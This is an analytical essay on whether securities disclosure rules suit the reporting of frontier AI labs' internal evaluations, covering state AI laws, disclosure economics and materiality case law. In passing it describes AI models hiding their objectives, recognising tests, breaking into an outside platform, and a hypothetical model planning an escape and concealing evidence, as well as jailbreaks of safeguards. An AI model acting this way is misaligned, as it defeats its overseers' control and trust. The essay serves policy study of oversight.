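# Securities disclosure law as a model for reporting internal evaluations of frontier AI models

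## What labs test internally and how securities disclosure works

Securities disclosure law sets what a company must tell its investors, when it must tell them, and what insiders may do with the information before it is public. The United States has been building these rules since 1933. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and their developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, hold comparable private information. They test a model before outsiders can use it and often use it internally before release, and until January 2026 no American state required them to publish what they found. Some writers want to borrow the securities rules more or less directly. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that public oversight "should begin with the corporate disclosure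 machinery we already have". How well that machinery would suit AI developers depends partly on what they learn from their tests.

### What labs test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers typically give the model a set of tasks, often with tools such as a code editor, and score the outcomes. They then compare the score with that of an older model or a human expert, or with a threshold the lab set beforehand. Whether a result is considered bad depends largely on which comparison they use.

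Tests of general ability measure how well a model does useful work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, single out RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, because both help show how far a model could automate AI research. Developers routinely publish scores on the two when they release a model. However, both benchmarks are hard to run reliably and take a lot of computing power. The strongest models may also be nearing the maximum score, so a flat score can mean either that a model is weak or that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement.

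Labs test for dangerous abilities to find out whether a model could help cause mass harm. The list in California's frontier AI statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a fair idea of the range: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; and escaping the control of the developer or user. Models have already done some of this outside the lab. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is putting its law into practice, they have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

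A model may have a dangerous ability and never misuse it, so labs also test behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its overseers or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report scores for persuasion, for how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answers, and for "evaluation awareness", the tendency to recognise when it is being tested. Evaluation awareness casts doubt on all the other scores, because good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere if the model can tell the test from real work.

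Safeguards are protections that a lab adds around a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests or monitors that track what the model does inside the company. Testers evaluate them by attacking them. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Such results can soon be out of date because a lab may fix a vulnerability within a month of its discovery, and publishing the details before the fix would mostly help attackers.

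### From training run to release

Labs run these tests at several points in a model's life. During training, they test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, mainly to see whether an expensive training run is going as planned. A poor score at this point may mean very little, because more training may raise it.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a lab uses a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. Tests beforehand should show whether the lab's staff and systems can safely rely on the model. Charnock and colleagues focus on work that shapes the lab's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. They worry that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could slip exploitable flaws into code or poison its successor's training data, even if no customer ever uses the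 model.

Before release, the lab tests the model again and reports some of the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. In practice, these stages can overlap. Anthropic has described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", so staff were already using it while it was still changing. A rule that applied only to finished models would not cover that period.

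### Bad for whom

A disappointing result shows that a model or a safeguard performs worse than the lab expected or claimed. An alarming result shows a dangerous ability or dangerous behaviour, whatever it means for profits. Disappointment is relative to a forecast or a promise and alarm is relative to possible harm, so a single result can be disappointing and alarming at once. Nor do investors and the public always lose together, as some invented examples show:

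| | Bad for the public | Not bad for the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad for investors** | Testers break a safeguard that the lab has advertised, on a model that can help to build a weapon (disappointing and alarming) | A costly new model scores barely above its predecessor (disappointing) |
| **Not bad for investors** | A model becomes far better at breaking into computer systems, and customers want it for defence (alarming) | A safeguard holds under attack, and abilities rise about as much as the lab forecast (neither) |

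Dangerous new abilities that investors welcome are an awkward case for securities disclosure. Charnock and colleagues note that before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a significant leap in the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic also reported that its own staff had become, on average, four times as productive with a preview version. A model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous in the hands of criminals, but banks and software companies would also pay for it, so news of such an ability could lead an investor to buy shares.

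A dangerous capability can also lower a lab's share price, because the lab may have to hold the model back or spend heavily on safeguards before it can sell access, and a government may step in. The net effect will vary from case to case, so the likely movement of a share price is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Securities disclosure in outline

US securities disclosure rests on two statutes that Congress passed after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register securities before selling them to the public and to give buyers a prospectus that describes the business and its risks, unless an exemption applies. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and put continuing duties on companies whose shares already trade. Those companies file periodic reports, chiefly the annual Form 10-K and the quarterly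 Form 10-Q (President Trump moved in 2025 to end quarterly reporting). They also report events on the SEC's list on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The ban on fraud applies regardless of a company's reporting status. Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbid material misstatements and half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to a decision. Since 2000, Regulation FD has required a reporting company that gives material news to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it to give the news to the public as well. Insiders must disclose material nonpublic information or abstain from trading on it, which for an ordinary employee means not trading on material results until the company has published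 them. Even under these rules, a company with no report due and no misleading statement to correct may generally keep bad news to itself.

Much of the disclosure regime did not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, when Strauss and O'Reilly wrote in October 2025. Both were then private and disclosed less about their finances and operations than listed companies did. The JOBS Act of 2012 had loosened the rules enough for them to raise vast sums without public filings. Strauss and O'Reilly propose closing that gap, but they would limit the filings to commercial risk and leave out runaway superintelligence, because they see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come from market competition. Their proposal is coherent as investor protection, but it does little for the public in the case above, where a company has every reason to report a leap in ability as good commercial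 news and much less reason to discuss the danger.

### The AI reporting laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of the newer statutes that focus on the dangers of AI, and took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). It covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

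New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and amended it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same date as the deadline for large developers to register with the state.

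The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office has enforced those duties since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported it would. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), dated 10 July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk".

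These laws are still changing. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). On 18 November 2026, California's governor announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The European code has gaps because signing is optional. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

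The two American statutes require large developers to publish a fairly narrow set of information about their tests. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The requirement does not cover results showing only that a model performed worse than its developer hoped. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also explicitly excludes investors' losses by not counting a fall in the value of equity as property damage.

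Release is also a narrow trigger, because both statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. Neither requires a public report on a model that stays in-house. Developers instead send a state office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every quarter.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* traces the thinking behind SB 53 to securities regulation, where publishing information is expected to let investors, customers and reputational pressure discipline firms. The essay doubts that this will work for catastrophic risk, because developers must describe their practices but need not prove them effective, and because the statute does not bar the release of a model that fails the developer's own tests. The first objection is fair, but the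 second is somewhat overstated. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a written promise not to release a model above some threshold is binding until the developer changes the framework, which it may do if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. GovAI describes a different purpose for disclosure, which is to give the government evidence for later policy and let public bodies check companies' claims, so it matters less whether investors read the reports.

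### Whether, to whom and when

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside the test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion, so his objection was to how the EU found out.

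A rule requiring labs to report test results must therefore specify whether a given result has to be disclosed, to whom, and when. Securities law bases the duty to disclose on what matters to a reasonable investor and on lists of reportable items, while the state AI laws base it on catastrophic harm. Securities law also generally favors telling everyone at once, which is sensible for an earnings shortfall but reckless for working instructions to defeat a safeguard. Timing may be the hardest part to carry over. An earnings report has a fixed date, but a worrying score can first appear on a half-trained checkpoint, recur in a stronger form once staff are using the model, and reach the public only with the system card. A disclosure rule has to specify which of those events starts the reporting period.

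## Why firms withhold bad results, and what compulsory disclosure changes

A lab with no duty to publish a bad test result can withhold it. Economists have argued since the early 1980s that outsiders who know a firm is withholding a result should assume the worst, which leaves the firm little reason not to publish. If this pressure always led firms to publish, a legal duty to disclose would add little. In practice, its effect depends heavily on what outsiders know about the testing.

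### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the buyer can count them after the sale, so the buyer would discover a lie. The seller can still be vague, but one who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. A seller who leaves the box unlabeled presumably has no apples. Buyers therefore assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller has said, and the seller does best by telling the whole truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds back product information.

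Investors' response to silence can push firms to publish even poor results, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose that every firm has run a test, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that investors value each firm at its expected score. If all the firms stay silent, investors value each at the average, 0.5, so any firm that scored above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those firms have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so every firm above 0.25 publishes too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only a firm that scored 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

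In Grossman's setting, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, even when the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the customer again. But he assumes that anyone can easily check the seller's statement. That is true of a diamond's weight, but not of a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has said what "best" means. AI evaluations include both kinds of claim. An outsider with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, but a claim that the safeguards are "robust" is much more like the doctor's. If a model never leaves the lab, outsiders can't even rerun the benchmark.

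### When outsiders don't know whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Smith derives Dye's answer in a set of Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove it, so investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether a firm has bad news or no news. Firms with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for firms with no news.

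The scores from before show how much they can hide. Suppose now that each firm ran the test with probability p. A firm with a score publishes it if it is above some cutoff t and otherwise stays silent. Some silent firms, a share 1 − p of all firms, never ran the test, and they are worth 0.5 on average. The others, a share p·t, ran it and scored below t, and they are worth t/2 on average. Investors value a silent firm at the weighted average of the two groups:

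[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t]

A firm that scored exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this value must equal t. Rearranging gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the positive solution is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a firm ran the test | Firms hide scores below | Share of silent firms that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
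| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When half of firms run the test (p = 0.5), investors value a firm that scored 0.05 and withheld the result at 0.41, about eight times its worth. They also value firms that never ran the test at 0.41, although those firms are worth 0.5 on average. The cutoff below which firms withhold their scores falls rather slowly as more firms run the test. When nine in ten run it, most silent firms are withholding a score, yet nearly a quarter of all scores still go undisclosed.

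Smith suggests that Dye's theory suits drug trials better than earnings. Trial results are verifiable, can greatly affect a firm's value, and arrive at times outsiders cannot predict, whereas a firm presumably always knows something useful about its own earnings. AI evaluations look much more like drug trials, although a missing score on one of the usual benchmarks would be conspicuous when a lab releases a model. Outsiders mostly don't know which checkpoints a lab tested for sabotage, or whether it tested any, so they can infer very little when it publishes no results.

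One remedy is to tell outsiders which tests were run. If everyone knows a firm has run the test, p is 1 and the cutoff is 0, so the firm publishes its score without any duty to do so. Investors value a firm at 0.5, which is fair, if everyone knows it has not run the test. A public register of tests could therefore achieve much of what a duty to publish results would, and labs could leave their methods and broken safeguards out of it. But the register would have to list every run. If a lab could run a noisy test five times and enter only one run, it would enter the best, and the best of five independent scores averages 0.83 on the scale above.

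Voluntary registration probably wouldn't be enough, because a lab could leave out the tests it regretted running. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has no information, but that the state can at least sometimes find out whether it does, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. California and New York require summaries of risk assessments, which are much less complete than a list of every test.

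### When publishing helps a rival

Unraveling also fails when publishing is costly. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 theory adds a fixed cost c to disclosure, and Smith derives the resulting cutoff, T, for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm at the cutoff gets T − c if it publishes and T/2, the average score of the silent firms, if it doesn't. These are equal when T = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, firms hide every score below 0.2, even though everyone knows they ran the test. If it costs 0.5 or more, no firm publishes.

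Investors are better off here than in Dye's case. They value a silent firm at 0.1, which is right on average, although they cannot tell a score of 0.02 from one of 0.18. A register of tests would therefore be useful even if labs had good reasons to withhold some results, because a registered test with no published result would suggest a poor score, and a regulator could ask about it.

The usual drawback of disclosure is that it helps competitors. Smith's notes distinguish news that encourages rivals from news that discourages them. Strong demand for a product that several firms sell may draw in new competitors, so a firm has reason not to reveal it. An advantage that rivals can't copy may make them retreat, so the firm will gladly announce it. By the same reasoning, a lab might advertise a high benchmark score and hide the evaluation showing which cheap training method produced it. Companies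 already do something similar under securities law, often redacting contracts they must file with the SEC.

Smith records the common criticism that the cost of disclosure should depend on the news rather than be fixed. It clearly does for alarming results, since details of the worst flaws in a safeguard are the most useful to attackers. Firms will not disclose those details no matter how much the public knows about testing, and they should not be forced to.

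A bigger difficulty for AI is that unraveling works only if the people who notice a firm's silence can penalize it. Investors can do this by offering less for its shares, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who hold no shares in the lab and never bought its product. And when customers want a dangerous ability, investors who suspect that a silent lab has a weak model will push it to publish its ability scores but may not care much about its tests for misuse. Market pressure should therefore bring out disappointing results more reliably than alarming ones. Getting a lab to disclose alarming results requires someone else with power over it, such as a regulator or a large customer who will not buy without seeing the tests.

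Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these theories can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear that shareholders will sue over a delay. OpenAI's announcement that its own models had broken into Hugging Face is likewise hard to explain if a lab cares only about its short-term valuation.

### What a duty to publish does to testing

A legal duty to disclose penalizes hiding a result, but firms may still hide it. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye 2013) assumes that firms weigh the cost of complying against the penalty if they are caught. In the example with p = 0.5, an expected penalty of 0.1 (the penalty times the chance of being caught) lowers the cutoff from 0.41 to 0.32, so firms still hide nearly a third of the scores. Firms disclose every score only if the expected penalty reaches 0.5, because when all other firms comply,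 investors assume that a silent firm never ran the test and value it at 0.5. Stanford Law School's essay on SB 53 points out that the statute's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be trivial for companies of this size.

The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that a firm can comply by not running the test. In the earlier example, under a perfectly enforced duty to publish any score, a firm that runs the test gets 0.5 on average, the same as a firm that doesn't. Testing gains the firm nothing on average, so even a small cost will deter it. Without the duty, and with half of all firms running the test, a firm that skips it gets 0.41. A firm that runs it can publish a good score and hide a bad one, which gives it 0.59 on average, so it would pay up to 0.17 for the test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined the case of a free test in 1985. In this example, every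 firm would run a free test if it could keep the result to itself, and unravelling would then lead firms to publish their scores, whereas under the duty no firm would have a reason to run the test.

Polinsky and Shavell work this out more fully for products that may injure their buyers. Each firm can pay to learn how risky its product is, and the cost differs from firm to firm. Knowing the risk has some value even when disclosure is mandatory, because the firm can set a better price. It has more value when disclosure is voluntary, because a firm that finds bad news can keep quiet, while a firm that never investigated suffers because customers suspect it of hiding bad news. More firms therefore investigate. Some find that their products are safer than customers feared and publish the results, so people who would wrongly have stayed away now buy. But other customers buy products they would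 have avoided had they known the risk. Either effect can be larger, and Polinsky and Shavell could find no simple condition that determines which.

This result does not apply directly to dangerous AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, the gain from extra testing comes from good news that firms publish, because a firm that finds bad news hides it and keeps selling. But a lab that finds a dangerous flaw can fix it or hold the model back without telling anyone. Such a test is useful even if the public never hears of it, so a rule that discourages testing could do more damage than Polinsky and Shavell allow for.

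*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that only lets a seller know something early from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. It concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much reason to gather information, and that requiring them to disclose is socially desirable. The example above supports this argument, since the firms would pay up to 0.17 for a test that improves nobody's score, mainly to escape suspicion. The argument that sellers gather too much information is less convincing for a safety test that leads to a repair.

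Under compulsory disclosure, labs would probably keep testing general ability, because they need those results to manage training runs and sell the model. The tests at risk are optional ones for dangers that no customer has asked about, where the lab gains little from knowing the result and could face a lot of trouble after publishing it. Outsiders would also find those tests the hardest to replace.

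Governments could require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should make them publish it, but they doubt that regulators know enough. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test their brakes only for a rider of 150 pounds, and do not make them test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for only 30 minutes, and need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, and they would grow faster because AI models change much faster than bicycles or mattresses.

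An imperfect list may still be better than leaving everything to the lab. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market when sellers choose what to measure, and that a planner could improve on this by raising the standard for a pass. A mandate should therefore specify how hard the test must be as well as its subject. For AI, that would include how much computing power testers may use and how long they may spend trying to bring out the ability. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, but they can choose an easy test because the law, as Stanford Law School points out, neither defines an adequate assessment nor prescribes a method.

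Liability is another way to keep firms testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, compulsory disclosure makes no difference if a firm must compensate every injured customer, however careful it was. Customers no longer need to know the risk, and the firm still wants to know it because it pays for the injuries. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, since a firm cannot pay out more than it has.

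### Mines and heart surgeons

Two bodies of field evidence show how compulsory disclosure affects safety. The first comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 1503 requires mining companies registered with the SEC to include their safety citations and injuries in their annual and quarterly reports, and to file a Form 8-K when they receive an imminent danger order, which signifies a particularly serious safety breach. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines owned by unregistered companies. Because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine regulator, already published the records on its website, the study could isolate the effect of putting the same facts in front of investors. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure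 as Tool for Social Change*, puts the number of registered owners at 151.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. Productivity fell by 0.9 per cent, which suggests that the companies had to spend something on safety. When a company reported an imminent danger order on a Form 8-K, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website, and the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse.

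This is good evidence that investors can push a company towards safety. The fall in citations is more persuasive than the fall in injuries, because inspectors write the citations, while a company might respond to publicity by reporting fewer injuries. But Dodd-Frank's disclosure rule applied to mines that inspectors visited anyway, so the companies did not control whether anyone looked for hazards. Woody also notes that the study counted citations per hour of inspection. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a duty to publish discourages testing, and its results are encouraging mainly for a rule that combines required tests with publication.

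Surgeons had more control over their own results. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The rates accounted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient knows more about that patient's condition than the statistician does. A surgeon could improve a published rate by operating well or by turning away patients likely to die.

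In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to find out which had happened. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states. Earlier studies had looked only at patients who had surgery, and surgeons can select those patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.77 million elderly people who had had heart attacks, a group doctors cannot select, whether or not they had surgery.

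The report cards changed who got surgery. Bypass patients in the two states were healthier after the report cards, by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent relative to patients elsewhere, as measured by their hospital use in the year before. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. The chance of bypass surgery within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said they now accepted only healthier candidates.

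Sicker patients did worse. Those who had been in hospital the year before their heart attack became about 2.3 percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, on a base of 9.4 per cent, and about half a point more likely to have another heart attack. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Hospital spending also rose. Yet the published figure improved. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, as the earlier studies had, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point.

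The report cards also helped hospitals sort patients better, and teaching hospitals took a larger share of the severe cases. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run benefits could be large. Even so, the selection problem is serious for AI, because a lab has more freedom than a surgeon. It writes many of its own tests and chooses the tools, prompts and number of attempts. If only the score becomes public, a lab that wants to look safe can test for a dangerous ability without trying very hard to find it. Publishing the test conditions would help, as would letting outsiders run some of the tests.

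### Whether anyone reads it

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object to mandated disclosure because people mostly do not read what companies must tell them, often could not understand it, and rarely make better decisions because of it. They mainly criticize documents, such as loan terms and privacy notices, given to ordinary people facing complicated choices. If they are right, most people will not read system cards either.

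Stanford Law School's essay adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples are weak evidence against disclosure, because a rule can reduce a harm without ending it. Finding out whether a rule reduced a harm requires comparing firms or states that had the rule with others that did not, as the mining and hospital studies do.

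The mining study partly supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider. The safety records were on a government website, where investors appear to have given them too little attention. When the same records appeared in SEC filings, fund managers sold shares and mines became safer. The researchers' explanation is that investors treat SEC filings as the "billboards of the financial community", but may not know about the regulator's website or may find its data hard to use. So Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique is largely right about information posted publicly for anyone who wants it, but much less so about information sent to professionals who already read that kind of document and can act on it.

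The hospital evidence raises a different problem for the critique, because it suggests that disclosure can change what a firm does even when few of the intended readers look at it. Surveys disagree about whether report cards affected many decisions, but surgeons cared about their scores, and many changed which patients they would accept. For AI, the choice of measure is therefore at least as important as the number of readers. If labs have to publish a score that they can improve by testing less thoroughly, some may test less whether or not the public reads the system card.

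## Which results count as material

Most duties under securities law depend on whether a fact is material, and the law has no list of test scores that companies must publish. Courts decide materiality case by case, often years later. They have sensible ways to judge how likely a fact is to matter, and how much. But these measure its importance to investors, and an alarming evaluation result may matter mostly to other people.

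### How courts judge importance

The basic definition comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. TSC's directors had asked shareholders to approve a sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34 per cent of the voting shares. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document sent to voters left out facts about how far National controlled TSC. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court feared that this standard would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

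Whether an AI lab's weak test score is material depends heavily on the total mix of information already available to investors. The score adds little if it comes from a public benchmark that outsiders have already run on the model, but a weak score on a private test of an unreleased model could be the only sign investors get that an expensive training run has failed.

Many evaluation results matter because of what they might lead to, which makes their materiality harder to judge. The Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, and then agreed to one. Shareholders who had sold their stock after the denials sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the companies have agreed on a price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on balancing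 the probability that the event will happen against its magnitude, in light of everything else the company is doing.

*Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, a New York University summary of the case, describes the materiality test as probability multiplied by magnitude. This is a useful start, but the Court set no numerical threshold for materiality. To judge the probability of a merger, it suggested looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. Casebriefs notes that no single factor is necessary or sufficient, short of the merger closing. A court judging an evaluation result could look for similar signs, such as whether staff took the result to the board, reran the evaluation or delayed a release. A lab that did all three would struggle to argue later that the result was trivial.

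A result can also be material without being statistically significant. Matrixx Initiatives earned about 70 per cent of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy, and was forecasting strong growth when doctors and researchers told it that some users had lost their sense of smell. Investors sued, and Matrixx argued that reports of side effects could not be material until there were enough of them to show a statistically significant link. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), reasoning that doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence, so reasonable investors may too. The Court added that the mere existence of such reports does not make them material, and that materiality depends on their source, content and context.

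Judging incidents by their content as well as their number is a good rule for rare misbehaviour by AI models. Suppose that a new model tries to copy itself out of the lab in 2 of 1,000 test runs and its predecessor did so in none of 1,000. Even if both models were equally prone to it, both incidents would fall in the new model's runs one time in four, so the difference is not statistically significant. But testers can read the record of each run, and a record showing that the model planned its escape and hid the evidence would be important even if it happened only once. Under the same rule, a lab would not have to announce every odd output, because an incident that turns out to be a broken test is very different from a planned escape.

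Accountants had a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 per cent in a figure such as net income was immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the SEC's staff accepted 5 per cent as a first step but warned companies and auditors not to rely on it alone. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or affects whether the company is complying with a regulation. The bulletin concerns financial statements and is not binding law, but small differences in evaluation results can matter for similar reasons. Two models that score one point either side of a lab's safety threshold are almost equally capable, but the lab may have promised to treat them very differently.

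### Expected losses

A hypothetical example shows how results rank under the investor test. If a result reveals a 1 per cent chance that a lab worth $1 trillion will lose half its value, the expected loss is $5 billion (0.01 × $500 billion), or 0.5 per cent of the lab's value. A 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in harm to outsiders is an expected harm of $10 billion, but it counts for shareholders only to the extent that the lab would pay for it.

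| What the result reveals | Expected harm to outsiders, before compensation | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of the lab's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that the next flagship model flops, costing the lab 15% of its value | None | $30 billion | 3% |
| 1% chance that the lab loses half its value | None | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, of which the lab pays $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% |
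| 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, which bankrupts the lab | $100 billion | $10 billion | 1% |

Shareholders' expected loss from the likely flop is thirty times their expected loss from the unlikely trillion-dollar catastrophe. They cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so if the harm in the last row were $20 trillion, their expected loss would still be $10 billion.

None of the four results would be material under a strict 5 per cent rule, which is a good reason not to adopt one. Under *Basic*, a court could well find a 1 per cent chance of losing half the company's value material, since few other events could do so much damage. It could also find that chance immaterial, because the expected loss is only 0.5 per cent of the company's value, less than many shares move on an ordinary day, and investors may already have assumed that a risk of that size exists. Securities lawyers would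 disagree about this case, and a lab's executives would have to decide it in a few days.

The table slightly understates the losses that the investor test would count because it includes only the compensation a lab would pay. After a catastrophe the lab would also lose customers, and a government might shut it down. An index fund would also lose money on the other companies it owns, so its managers have some reason to care about harm that the lab never pays for. But *TSC* and *Basic* concern decisions about one company's shares, and a plaintiff would probably struggle to persuade a court to count losses elsewhere in a portfolio.

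The size of the company matters too. An expected loss of $5 billion is 0.5 per cent of a lab worth $1 trillion but only 0.125 per cent of a company worth $4 trillion. If both had trained equally dangerous models, the larger company would have the better argument for not disclosing the result. That makes sense for its investors, who have less at stake per dollar invested, but not for the people the model might harm.

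### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's share offering is a recent test of how much information about AI danger reaches investors. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its registration statement on Form S-1, which SEC rules require to describe the material factors that make the shares risky. The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so the lab in the example above is plausible.

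The risk factors in Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). On misalignment, Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, ABC News, 2026). It also warned that misaligned models could do damage inside the company, because its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research.

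*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning to investors that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". This warning is material because it bears on all the company's other safety claims, and a list of benchmark scores would not have revealed it.

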